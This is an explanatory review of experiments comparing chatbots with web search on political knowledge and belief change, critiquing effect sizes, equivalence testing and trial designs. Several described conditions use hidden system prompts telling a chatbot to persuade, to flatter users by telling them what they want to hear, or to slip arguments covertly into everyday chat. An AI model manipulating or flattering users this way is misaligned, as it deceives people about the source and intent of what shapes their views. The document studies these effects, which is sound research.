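# Does talking to an AI chatbot change beliefs more than searching the web? What the experiments show

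## What is being compared, and how belief change is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, that people converse with in writing. Many people now ask chatbots the kinds of questions they used to type into a search engine, including questions about politics. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, estimated that as many as 13% of eligible UK voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 general election. Because chatbots sometimes make false statements in fluent prose, and whoever runs one can instruct it to push a view, researchers have begun to test how these conversations affect people's beliefs.

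Researchers usually run randomised experiments. They ask participants what they believe, assign them at random to a chatbot or to something else, and ask again afterwards. Random assignment matters because people who prefer chatbots probably differ in other ways from people who prefer search engines. Some experiments measure beliefs (how true a person thinks a factual claim is), and others measure attitudes (how far a person favours a policy, a politician or a product). Someone can learn a lot about immigration and still want the same immigration policy, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

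The "something else" varies a great deal between experiments, and an effect size is hard to interpret until one knows what it was.

### How a chat differs from a search

A person searching the web types a few words and chooses which pages to open from a ranked list, while a person using a chatbot writes a question in ordinary sentences and gets one composed answer. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) built both kinds of tool for an experiment in *Generative Echo Chamber?*. Their search engine returned a list of articles, each with its title and first 200 characters, and participants clicked through to read. Their chatbot retrieved passages from relevant articles and passed them, along with the conversation so far, to GPT-4, which used them to write a reply.

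Because the model receives the earlier conversation each time, a person can object to an answer and get a reply to that objection. With a search engine, the person can only enter a new query. The chatbot can also fit its answers to the person's own reasons, though the evidence so far shows only a modest gain in persuasion from personalization. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving models participants' starting views and, in some versions, their age, gender and politics added about 0.4 points of persuasion on a 100-point scale. That figure covers only the effect of the extra personal data, since a model without it still responds to what the person types.

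The two tools also differ in who picks the sources. People searching the web choose their own. Many current chatbots can also search the web, but the software determines whether to search, what to search for and which results to use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat ran a web search for 140 of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Some claims in the answers came from pages the answers did not cite. One experiment may therefore test a chatbot that works from its training, and another may test one that reads live web pages.

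It is unclear which way these differences should push beliefs. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, argue that people gain deeper knowledge by finding and combining sources themselves than by reading a summary, even when the core facts are the same. But Sharma and colleagues point out that a summary of many articles may show people views they would have skipped in a list.

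Apart from the difference in format, researchers can give a chatbot a system prompt, a set of instructions that the participant does not see. Many have used it to tell the chatbot to persuade. The plainest instruction in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues was "Be as persuasive as you can". For one condition of *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, the researchers told the model to persuade without using counterevidence or reasoning. A chatbot with such a prompt differs from the one most people consult about a tax rule or a vaccine.

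A trial of chat against search changes most of these features together, and usually also changes how long people spend and how much they read. Any difference in belief change therefore reflects the combined effect of all these changes. Finding no difference doesn't rule out individual effects, since two features could push beliefs in opposite directions and cancel out. Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this by having both tools draw on the same 47 documents for each topic, which kept the available material the same while the presentation differed. As a result, neither tool had access to the open web.

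### Three separate questions

Discussions of chatbot persuasion often run together three questions that need different experiments:

- Does a neutral chatbot inform people better than a web search?
- Does a chatbot with instructions to persuade move people more than a web search?
- Does a dialogue move people more than the same facts in writing?

To test whether a chatbot informs people, researchers need claims they know to be true or false. Luettgau and colleagues used eight true statements and eight false ones, and measured a gain in knowledge as a rise in belief in the true statements and a fall in belief in the false ones. Even a large change in belief doesn't count as a gain if it goes in the wrong direction.

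When researchers instruct a chatbot to persuade, they measure success as movement towards the side they assigned, which may be right, wrong or a matter of taste. One would expect such a chatbot to change beliefs more than a list of search results with no assigned side, but surprisingly few studies test this directly. Luettgau and colleagues instructed a chatbot to persuade, but they compared it with the same chatbot without those instructions, not with search.

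Testing whether conversation itself changes beliefs more than writing does is difficult because both must present the same facts. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations averaging nine minutes with a 200-word persuasive message that a model had written. The conversations may well have carried more facts than the message, in which case some of their advantage would come from the extra facts and not from the back-and-forth.

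The answer to one of these questions does not answer another. If a chatbot instructed to persuade changes beliefs more than a short written argument does, we still would not know whether someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about nuclear power will change their mind more than someone who searches the web.

### What the other group does

Comparison conditions run roughly from easy to hard for a chatbot to beat.

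In the easiest comparison to run, the control group answers the questions twice with no activity in between. If the chatbot group's beliefs change more, the cause could be the facts it read, the conversation, or a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. Scheffler's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* quotes a vaccination trial's senior author as saying that this comparison "isn't really a fair test".

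A somewhat stricter test has the comparison group talk to a chatbot about a subject unconnected with the belief. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used a neutral, non-political topic, and in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had people discuss their impressions of autumn. Because both groups chat with a machine, the novelty of doing so can't explain a difference between them. But the comparison group learns nothing relevant to the belief, so the difference could come entirely from the information, and a leaflet might have produced it just as well.

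In some experiments, the comparison group reads a fixed text, such as a fact sheet, an official web page or a written argument. The most useful designs also include an easier comparison, such as a chat about something irrelevant. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) assigned people to a debunking dialogue, in which the chatbot tries to argue them out of a belief, to a list of the known facts, or to an irrelevant chat. Comparing the three groups shows how much of the dialogue's effect the facts produce by themselves.

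People searching the web can look into their own doubts and stop when they are satisfied, which a fact sheet does not allow. They can also land on poor pages, so the order is not strict, and a well-made official leaflet might be harder to beat than a hurried search. Search comes last because it is what many people would do if they did not ask a chatbot.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Three groups start with an average belief in a false claim of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100.

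| Group (invented numbers) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Fact sheet | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Nothing | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The chat has a 10-point effect compared with no intervention and a 2-point effect compared with the fact sheet. It is also 25% more effective than the fact sheet, since 10 is 25% more than 8. All three figures correctly describe the same data, but a reader who sees only the first won't know that the fact sheet had an effect four-fifths as large as the chat's.

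### Scales, Cohen's d and intervals

Most of the experiments measure belief either on a 7-point scale, where people tick a box between "disagree" and "agree", or on a 0–100 scale, where they give a number. One step on the 7-point scale equals about 17 points out of 100, so it can miss small changes in one person. For example, a participant in *Just the Facts* went from 80 to 70 in the belief that the Kennedy assassination was more complex than the official account. On a 7-point scale, that person might have ticked the same box twice. Averages over hundreds of people can pick up smaller changes, because some people will be close enough to the edge of a box that a small change moves them into the next one.

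Asking people to rate their belief both before and after the chat lets researchers account for the large differences in where people start, but they still need a comparison group. If an experiment admits only people who hold a belief strongly, some of them will have given a higher rating than they usually would, and their second rating will tend to be lower even if the chat has no effect. The effect of the chat is therefore the change in the chat group minus the change in the comparison group.

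To compare results across scales, researchers often use Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the changes in the invented example have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 10-point effect is a d of 0.5, which by convention counts as medium, and the 2-point effect is a d of 0.1, half of what counts as small. The same effect can look much larger or smaller depending on the unit. Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes to a universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on their five-point scale. When they treated one of their three questions as a yes-or-no vote, the shift was 21 percentage points. The same shift in points also gives a larger Cohen's d in a group whose members answer alike,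 because the standard deviation is smaller. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the ratings and others by that of the changes, which also changes d.

Any such number comes from a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different one. An interval expresses this uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A 95% credible interval, its Bayesian counterpart, has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data, the statistical model and the researchers' prior assumptions. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that the two intervals are similar when those prior assumptions are loose. The interval's width matters most when reading the trials, and it shrinks as the number of participants grows.

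If each invented group had 200 people, the chat's 2-point advantage over the fact sheet would have a 95% interval from about −2 to 6. The interval includes zero, so the researchers would report no significant difference. But the data would also be compatible with a 6-point advantage, which is large when the fact sheet's whole effect is 8 points.

### When two tools count as equal

"No significant difference" can mean either that there is no difference worth caring about or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) note in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles and estimated that between 76% and 85% of those discussing a non-significant finding misinterpreted it as the absence of an effect.

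A non-significant result in a small trial of chat against search doesn't show that the two have the same effect. *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) found no significant differences in learning among 194 people. If half of them used each tool, the 95% confidence interval for a standardised difference would extend nearly 0.3 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

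To show that two tools are practically the same, researchers must first say how large a difference would matter. They fix a region of practical equivalence, a range around zero within which they will treat any difference as negligible, and they fix it before seeing the data. Kruschke (2018), in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation*, sets out the rule for comparing it with the 95% credible interval:

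- If the whole interval lies inside the region, accept that the tools are practically equivalent.
- If the whole interval lies outside the region, conclude that they differ by enough to matter.
- In every other case, withhold judgement.

Equivalence tests that use confidence intervals follow the same logic, usually with a 90% interval.

Suppose the researchers in the invented example chose to treat any difference between −3 and 3 points as too small to matter. With 200 people in each group, the interval runs from −2 to 6, which extends above 3, so the result is undecided. With 5,000 in each group, the same 2-point difference would have an interval from about 1.2 to 2.8. That interval excludes zero, so the chat is better than the fact sheet, but it lies entirely between −3 and 3, so the advantage is too small to matter by the researchers' standard.

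When an interval extends past both ends of the region, the data still allow a difference large enough to matter in either direction. Readers can mistake this for strong agreement with "no difference" because the interval contains the entire region.

The usefulness of this rule depends on how the region is chosen. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing its limits on the smallest effect of interest, but there is no general formula for that, and a wide region makes equivalence easy to show. Two points on a 100-point scale may be trivial for one person deciding about one claim, but less so for a government choosing how to inform millions. Velez and colleagues had some participants spend eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped arguments into ordinary conversations, and found a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.07. Anyone who regards a tenth of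 a standard deviation as negligible can call this shift negligible, because the whole interval is below that limit. Someone worried about a close referendum might set the limit below 0.07, and would then have to leave the question open.

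## The UK AI Security Institute trial: chatbots against internet search on four political issues

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has run one of the few trials to compare chatbots directly with web search on political facts. Most of the nine researchers (Luettgau and colleagues) work at the institute, but one works at Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude was among those tested. Before the trial, the researchers surveyed people to find out how many ask chatbots about politics.

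### How many voters asked a chatbot

In the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024, the researchers surveyed 2,499 UK adults who were eligible to vote. They weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socio-economic grade. Among the 1,024 chatbot users, 32% (about 328 people, or 13% of the whole sample) had asked a chatbot about current affairs or political issues in the previous four weeks, slightly more than had used one for work or education.

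The 13% figure probably overstates how many people used a chatbot to help them vote. The question covered any UK political issue or current affairs, so the figure includes people who were simply curious about a news story. In the same survey, people also chose from a list of sources, such as television and newspapers, the ones they had used over the past four weeks to find out about UK politics or current affairs. Only 9% ticked chatbots, against 54% for television and 29% for internet search. The two questions are close in meaning, so the gap between 9% and 13% gives some idea of how much the wording matters.

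Among people who had asked a chatbot about politics, 89% found the answers useful and 87% thought they were accurate. These ratings are weak evidence about whether chatbots inform people, because someone who looks up a fact they don't know can't easily judge whether the answer is right.

More people now use AI for news. One in five UK adults use tools such as ChatGPT to keep up with the news, according to *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026), a release from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The figure isn't comparable with the 13%, because Ofcom asked about news in general and, as its *News Report 2026* (2026) explains, designed its questions to include news that people come across by accident.

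### How the trial worked

For the main trial, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 1,147 UK residents through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They assigned 563 to an internet search engine and 584 to a chatbot. Of the chatbot group, 192 used OpenAI's GPT-4o, 211 used Claude 3.5 and 181 used a model from the French company Mistral. The chatbots had no instructions to persuade anyone.

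The trial had four steps:

1. Participants rated how far they agreed with a set of statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).
2. The researchers picked two of the four topics at random for each person to research.
3. Participants researched those two topics with the tool they had been given, and did nothing about the other two.
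4. They rated the statements on all four topics again.

The two topics that a person did not research serve as that person's control. Someone may answer differently the second time because they have thought about the question or are tired. Such changes should appear in all four topics, so the researchers can subtract them.

Half the statements were true and half were false. Luettgau and colleagues describe a set of 16, but their supplement lists 16 for each topic, or 64 in all. The precision of their estimates suggests that participants rated all 64. The true statements came from reports by UK think tanks of differing political leanings. They include the statements that the UK's ten warmest years on record have all occurred since 2002 and that a prison place costs about as much as a year at Eton College. The false ones include the claims that 5G mobile networks spread COVID-19 and that violent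 crime has risen by more than half since 2010.

A few of the true/false labels are questionable. The list of true statements includes "Today, 50% of UK energy is already provided by renewables", but renewables supply about half of the UK's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy. The list of false statements includes the claim that some scientists have said lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, though some have said so. A participant who checked either statement carefully would have moved in the direction the researchers scored as wrong. This probably lowers measured learning in both groups. It could also distort the comparison if one tool brought up such details more often than the other.

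### What participants learned

The researchers measured knowledge as the gap between a person's ratings of true and false statements. True statements already scored higher on average at the start. If researching a topic informs people, the gap should grow more on the topics they researched than on the others.

The main result is a "four-way interaction", one number combining four comparisons: after versus before, true versus false, researched versus not researched, and chatbot versus search. An example with invented numbers makes it easier to follow.

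| Average gap between true and false (invented numbers) | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot group, researched topics | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Chatbot group, other topics | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Search group, researched topics | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| Search group, other topics | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.07 |

In this example, the chatbot group's gap grew by 0.40 on researched topics and by 0.10 on the others, so research with a chatbot added 0.30. The same subtraction gives 0.28 for search. The four-way interaction is the difference between 0.30 and 0.28, which is 0.02. A positive number means that people learned more with the chatbot than with search.

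The study's coefficients are in log-odds rather than rating points because the researchers used a statistical model designed for ratings in ordered steps. Research with either tool had an effect of 0.26 (95% credible interval 0.19 to 0.32), which means it raised the odds of a higher rating for a true statement, relative to a false one, by about 29%. The extra effect of the chatbot over search was 0.02 (95% credible interval −0.09 to 0.13).

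An effect of 0.26 is modest, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.14, which is below what researchers usually call small. A small gain isn't surprising, because people spent roughly nine minutes on each topic and then answered detailed questions, some of which their research may not have covered.

Luettgau and colleagues ran the same analysis on three other outcomes. For trust, participants rated statements such as "I trust experts to report accurate information about climate change", along with matching statements of distrust. For political views, they rated progressive and conservative opinions on the four topics. The researchers also counted changes of opinion that crossed the middle of the scale, which they called extremism.

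| Outcome | Effect of research with either tool | Extra effect of chatbot over search |
|---|---|---|
| True against false beliefs | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) |
| Distrust against trust | −0.08 (−0.17 to 0.01) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Progressive against conservative views | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) |
| Extremism | −0.07 (−0.16 to 0.03) | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.13) |

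After doing research, people agreed more with progressive opinions and less with conservative ones, and the shift was almost as large as the gain in knowledge. It was about the same size in the search group as in the chatbot group, so it doesn't seem to be peculiar to chatbots. If the trial had included only chatbots, the shift would have looked like evidence for the common worry that they push people to the left.

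The extremism measure is less useful because it counts only people who cross the middle of the scale. Someone who moves from mild agreement to complete agreement has become more extreme in the ordinary sense but isn't counted. The researchers also placed the middle at 3.5, although the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, so someone who moves from a neutral 4 to a 3 counts as having switched sides, while someone who moves from 4 to 5 does not.

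The chatbot group spent an average of 17.9 minutes on the two research tasks, just under 10% less than the search group's 19.8 minutes. The interval for this difference is well away from zero.

### Did the trial show that the tools are equally good?

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots increase political knowledge "to the same extent" as internet search. The best estimate fits that conclusion. In their model, 0.26 is the average of the two groups' gains, which puts the chatbot group's gain at about 0.265 and the search group's at about 0.247, a difference of 7%. It is harder to say how far the true difference could be from this estimate.

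Before the analysis, Luettgau and colleagues set a region of practical equivalence from −0.05 to 0.05. Under Kruschke's rule, a result supports equivalence only if the whole credible interval falls inside this region. The interval runs from −0.09 to 0.13, past both ends, so the result is undecided. They noted that the interval "fully encloses" the region and mistakenly took this as further support for finding no difference.

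The interval is wide relative to the average gain of 0.26. It runs from a difference of about a third of that gain in favour of search to half of it in favour of the chatbot. With the average held at 0.26, the lower end corresponds to gains of 0.21 with a chatbot and 0.30 with search, so chatbot users would have learned 30% less. The upper end corresponds to gains of 0.32 with a chatbot and 0.19 with search, so chatbot users would have learned about two-thirds more.

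A trial of this size had almost no chance of meeting the researchers' own standard. Even with an estimate of exactly zero, the interval would have run from −0.11 to 0.11, more than twice as wide as the region. Because intervals shrink with the square root of the number of participants, the researchers would have needed about 5,500 people, nearly five times as many, and an estimate very close to zero. They did no formal power analysis (a calculation of how many participants a study needs) and based the sample size on similar studies.

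The interval may understate the uncertainty. The statistical model lets participants differ in their general tendency to agree with statements, but it uses the same learning rate for everyone in a group. People surely differ in how much they learn from nine minutes of reading, and leaving out this variation usually makes intervals too narrow.

The labels on the graph of average ratings don't fit well with the researchers' description of the belief change in the two groups as "nearly identical". According to the labels, ratings of true statements rose by 0.13 points in the chatbot group and 0.08 in the search group, while ratings of false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10. The gap between true and false therefore grew by 0.31 points with a chatbot, about 70% more than the 0.18 with search. It isn't clear whether the labels already subtract the change on topics that people didn't research. If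 they don't, a larger change on those topics in the chatbot group could explain why the statistical model shows so little difference between the groups. If they do, the graph and the model are hard to reconcile.

#### A wider region of equivalence

The ±0.05 range was arguably too strict, since it is less than a tenth of a point on the rating scale. The documentation for the statistical software function *rope_range* gives a default region of −0.18 to 0.18 for models in log-odds, based on treating a Cohen's d below 0.1 as negligible. The trial's interval fits inside that region, so the two tools are equivalent by this looser standard.

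The looser standard is hard to justify here, though. The average gain in the trial was 0.26, so a limit of 0.18 would treat a difference of 70% of that gain as too small to matter. Changing the limit after seeing the result also removes the protection of fixing it in advance. The objection still has some force, because if a difference of a tenth of a rating point doesn't matter to anyone, neither tool's advantage matters much. The fair summary would then be that brief research has a small effect on political knowledge whichever tool people use.

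Etz, Chávez de la Peña and colleagues (2024) also criticize the rule itself. In *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, they show that its result can depend on the units in which researchers express an effect. That could matter in a close case, but here the interval would still extend well past both ends of the region if the effect were expressed in odds ratios instead of log-odds.

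#### The comparison of statistical models

Luettgau and colleagues gave a second argument for their finding of no difference between chatbot users and search users. They fitted one statistical model that distinguished the two groups and another that didn't, then compared the models using the Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC). WAIC estimates how well a model would predict new ratings, with a penalty for complexity. The model that distinguished the groups scored no better than the other.

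This is evidence against a large difference, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of region. If chatbots had misled people badly while search informed them, knowing which tool each person used would have improved the predictions. But the score isn't sensitive enough to detect a moderate difference, because most of the variation in the ratings comes from other factors, such as which statement people are rating and how readily they agree with statements in general. A difference at the top of the interval, with chatbot users learning two-thirds more, would have improved the score by only a few units, on a chart whose axis spans 300.

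The trial gives a much clearer answer to a different question, whether chatbots misinform people. Even at the bottom of the interval for the difference, chatbot users ended up better at telling true statements from false ones on the topics they researched. In its summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute rightly says that chatbots "left people better informed, not worse". It describes the gain as "roughly the same" as with search engines, which is closer to the evidence than "the same extent". It also says the result held on all four issues, but the paper has no separate estimates for each issue.

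### Chatbots told to persuade or to flatter

Luettgau and colleagues ran further experiments to test whether a chatbot with a hidden agenda would inform people less well than an ordinary one. All 1,711 participants used GPT-4o. Of these, 355 had a version with a persuasive system prompt, 488 had one with a sycophantic prompt, and the rest had neither prompt.

For the persuasive version, the researchers randomly picked one of two opposing sets of opinions on each topic and told the model to persuade the user of it. For example, the model might have to argue that immigration should fall or that current levels are acceptable. It could use only accurate information and logical arguments. For the sycophantic version, the researchers gave the model the user's opinions from the first questionnaire and told it to defer to them and tell users what they wanted to hear.

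These prompts made no detectable difference to knowledge. The extra effect over the ordinary chatbot was 0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12. This interval also extends past both ends of the region of practical equivalence, so the result is inconclusive.

Luettgau and colleagues write in the abstract that chatbots matched internet search across "issues, models, and prompting strategies". This comparison doesn't support so broad a claim, because nobody in these experiments used a search engine. The chatbots prompted to persuade can be compared with search only indirectly, by adding their estimated difference from the ordinary chatbot to the ordinary chatbot's estimated difference from search. Both estimates are uncertain. Assuming that the separate samples are comparable, the difference between these chatbots and search is about 0.05, with a rough interval from −0.09 to 0.19.

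A bigger problem is that the analysis doesn't account for which side the chatbot argued. The statistical model includes terms for time, whether a statement was true, whether the person researched the topic and the type of prompt, but none for the assigned side. Suppose the chatbot argues for lower immigration with 100 people and moves each of them half a point in that direction, then argues the opposite with another 100 and moves each of them half a point the other way. The average change across all 200 is zero, so the analysis would show no effect even though the chatbot persuaded everyone.

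The same thing can happen with the factual statements, because the true ones support different sides. One true statement about immigration is that housing asylum seekers costs more than £8 million a day. Another is that migrants from Europe have recently paid more in taxes than they received in benefits. A chatbot that argues for lower immigration will probably mention the first and leave out the second, and one that argues the other way will do the reverse. Users in each group could learn a one-sided set of facts while the average belief in true statements rises just as it would with a neutral chatbot.

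Sycophancy raises a similar problem. If a chatbot that defers to its users makes progressives more progressive and conservatives more conservative, the average opinion may barely change. The extremism measure wouldn't detect this either, because people whose existing views get stronger don't cross the middle of the scale.

The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a chatbot arguing a side with accurate information teaches people about as many facts, on average, as one that doesn't. They can't show whether the chatbot changed people's minds in the direction it argued. Hackenburg and colleagues measured movement towards the assigned side and found that chatbots can shift political attitudes considerably. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) gives the total number of participants in their trials as nearly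 77,000.

### Who took part, and which tools they used

The survey sample matched the UK population on several characteristics, but the trial sample did not. Across all the experiments, fewer than 3% of participants were over 65, compared with 23% aged 65 or over in the weighted survey. More than half of the participants had been to university, and only 6% had never used a chatbot. Among those who said how they voted in the Brexit referendum, Remain voters outnumbered Leave voters by nearly two to one.

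Random assignment keeps these imbalances from favouring one tool, but they could limit how well the result applies to the whole electorate. The trial included few people who had hardly used a chatbot, and such people may write vaguer questions or trust the answers too readily.

Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one country, one election cycle, four issues and a handful of models in short sessions. They left out models known to have a strong political slant, which they suggest might change beliefs more. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024, and the institute notes that results may differ with newer models.

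The trial's contrast between chatbots and search is less common now because both tools have changed. The search group had no AI assistance, but most search engines now put an AI-written summary on the results page. The researchers also note that they did not test the newest chatbots, which can typically search the web.

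## Two smaller trials that also found no difference between chat and search

The finding that chatbots and search teach people about equally well would be more convincing if it also held in other countries, with other questions and other measures of learning. Two more trials partly test this. One compared ChatGPT with Google on American crime rates and vaccine safety. The other compared a chatbot with a search engine on old debates, such as whether to ban bottled water.

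### ChatGPT, Google or no help

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, ran two survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. They randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google Search or a control group with no outside help. They preregistered six hypotheses, recording their predictions before collecting the data.

People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, and they were confident in what they had learned. People who used Google learned about as much and were about as confident. This held in both samples and on both topics.

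A tie between chat and search is hard to interpret without a comparison group that had no help. Suppose that chat users and search users both get 60% of the questions right on a quiz. If people with no help get 40%, each tool added 20 points. If they also get 60%, the tie is uninformative, because either the tools taught nothing or the quiz failed to detect what people learned. Taylor and Richey's control group did worse than both the chat users and the search users, so both tools helped.

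With a control group, researchers can also compare any difference between the tools with the effect of each tool. In the UK trial, the two topics that each participant did not research served as the control.

The finding of no difference between chat and search is less certain than their advantage over no help, because the experiments may have missed a small difference. Taylor and Richey cautiously conclude that chatbots are "not necessarily more impactful" than ordinary searches.

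People who used ChatGPT did better than people who used Google on one outcome, comprehension of the material they had researched. This is compatible with a tie on learning, because Google users may have come across more facts by opening several pages but understood less of what they read. The difference could also be due to chance, since a study that compares groups on several outcomes is more likely to find a difference on at least one. The result is interesting mainly because it runs against Melumad and Yun's experimental finding that chatbots leave people with a shallower understanding.

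Crime rates and vaccine safety are both questions of fact, so these experiments give more direct evidence about beliefs than a study of opinions would. However, the article is from 2024, and people used a version of ChatGPT far weaker than today's.

### Looking into a debate with GPT-5 mini or a search engine

*Search or Chat?*, a 194-person study by Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and two co-authors, used a more recent model and defined learning differently. Three of the four researchers work at GESIS, a social science institute in Cologne. They built a search engine that took its results from Brave, which has its own web index, and a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model.

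Each participant got one of four statements at random: that bottled water should be banned, that school uniforms should be compulsory, that more people should become vegetarian, and that social media is good for society.

Participants first listed arguments for and against the statement, rated their agreement on a 7-point scale and explained their position in a few sentences. They then researched the topic with the tool they were given for as long as they liked, but had to enter at least one query or prompt. Afterwards they repeated the writing and rating.

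The researchers predicted that the chatbot group would come up with fewer new arguments and reason less critically about their own position.

#### Scoring the answers

The first measure, "argument expansion", was the number of arguments, for or against, that a person listed after the research but not before. The second, critical reasoning, was a score from 0 to 4 for the person's explanation of their final position, with up to two points for coherence and up to two for the perspectives it mentioned.

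Three of the researchers scored 20 responses by hand to agree on the criteria, and GPT-5 mini then scored the rest. One researcher looked over the argument counts and rescored 20 random responses for each measure. Agreement between the model and the researcher, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.91 for new arguments and 1 for both parts of the reasoning score.

That is good agreement, but 20 responses is a small sample. If the model's and the researcher's marking differed on one response in ten overall, they would still match on all 20 about 12% of the time. The same model also served as both the chatbot and the marker, which could bias the scores. Chat users had just been reading prose by GPT-5 mini, and some of them probably reused its phrasing. If the model recognises arguments in its own style more easily, or rates them as more coherent, the scores would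 favour the chatbot group. There is no sign that this happened, but a check on 20 responses from both groups together would be unlikely to reveal a modest bias.

The researchers changed the argument measure from the one they had preregistered. They had planned to subtract the number of arguments a person listed before the research from the number listed afterwards, but most participants didn't repeat their earlier arguments the second time. Someone who listed three arguments before and three different ones after would have scored zero under the original plan, but scores three under the new measure.

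Changing a measure after seeing the data is usually a warning sign, because researchers can pick the version that gives them the result they want. It is less worrying here because the researchers disclosed the change and gave a sensible reason for it, and the new measure didn't support their prediction.

A more serious problem is that a new argument needn't come from the research. People asked twice for arguments about school uniforms will think of a few more on their own if they avoid repeating themselves. The study had no group that simply answered twice, so nobody can tell how many of the new arguments came from the tools. Taylor and Richey's experiments did include such a control group.

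#### Arguments, reasoning and time

The two groups scored almost the same on both measures of learning. The intervals below follow from the published averages and standard errors.

| Outcome | Chat | Search | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arguments | 2.77 | 2.58 | 0.19 (−0.39 to 0.77) |
| Critical reasoning (0–4) | 2.82 | 2.85 | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.22) |
| Time with the tool (seconds) | 479 | 329 | 150 (72 to 228) |

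For new arguments, the interval runs from chat users doing about 15% worse than the search group's average to about 30% better. This is fairly good evidence against the strong form of the researchers' prediction, that chatbots leave people knowing much less about a debate. If that were true, chat users should have fallen behind by more than 0.4 of an argument.

The researchers had planned for about 200 participants, enough to give them a 90% chance of detecting a medium effect (a Cohen's f of 0.25, which for two groups is the same as a Cohen's d of 0.5). The results rule out a difference that large. In standard deviations, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.4 for new arguments and from about −0.3 to 0.25 for critical reasoning.

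But half a standard deviation is a large difference to expect between two tools. In the UK trial, the whole effect of doing research, with either tool, was equivalent to a d of about 0.14. The two trials measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that any realistic difference between chat and search would be well below what this study could reliably detect. If the true difference were 0.2, the study would have had about a one in five chance of detecting it. For a 90% chance, it would have needed about 1,240 people.

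The only clear difference was that chat users spent longer with their tool, averaging eight minutes compared with five and a half for search users. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen suggest that chat may have been more engaging, or less efficient because people had to read long replies. Chat users sent about three prompts each, while search users made about four queries and clicks in total, so much of the extra time probably went on reading. Luettgau and colleagues found chat slightly quicker, so neither result supports a general rule about which tool saves time.

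Because the chat group spent longer with its tool, it produced fewer new arguments per minute, about 0.35 compared with the search group's 0.47. Someone with only five minutes might therefore learn more from a search, but the study can't establish this because participants chose when to stop, and some may have kept reading long after they had enough to write down. Participants don't seem to have found chat slow. On a 5-point scale, they rated the chatbot's efficiency at 4.22 and the search engine's at 4.16.

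They also felt they had learned about the same amount, averaging 3.85 after chat and 3.88 after search. They were almost equally certain of their final opinions, at 4.37 after chat and 4.36 after search.

### Did anyone change their mind?

The researchers treated attitude change as a side question, but it is the study's closest measure of persuasion. They grouped participants by how their agreement with the statement had changed. Judging from the percentages, there were 98 chat users and 96 search users.

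| Attitude after research | Chat | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.3% (65 people) | 67.7% (65 people) |
| Strengthened | 16.3% (16) | 17.7% (17) |
| Weakened | 12.2% (12) | 11.5% (11) |
| Flipped to the other side | 5.1% (5) | 3.1% (3) |

About a third of each group gave a different answer the second time. In the chat group, 16 people became more sure of their side and 17 became less sure or switched. In the search group, the figures were 17 and 14. These results give no hint that chatbots harden opinions or talk people out of them.

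The groups are small, however, and it is worth working out how much uncertainty that leaves. The standard error of a difference between two percentages is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who changed their answer and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With a share of about 0.33 and about 97 people in each group, this comes to 0.0675, or 6.75 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which is about 13 points.

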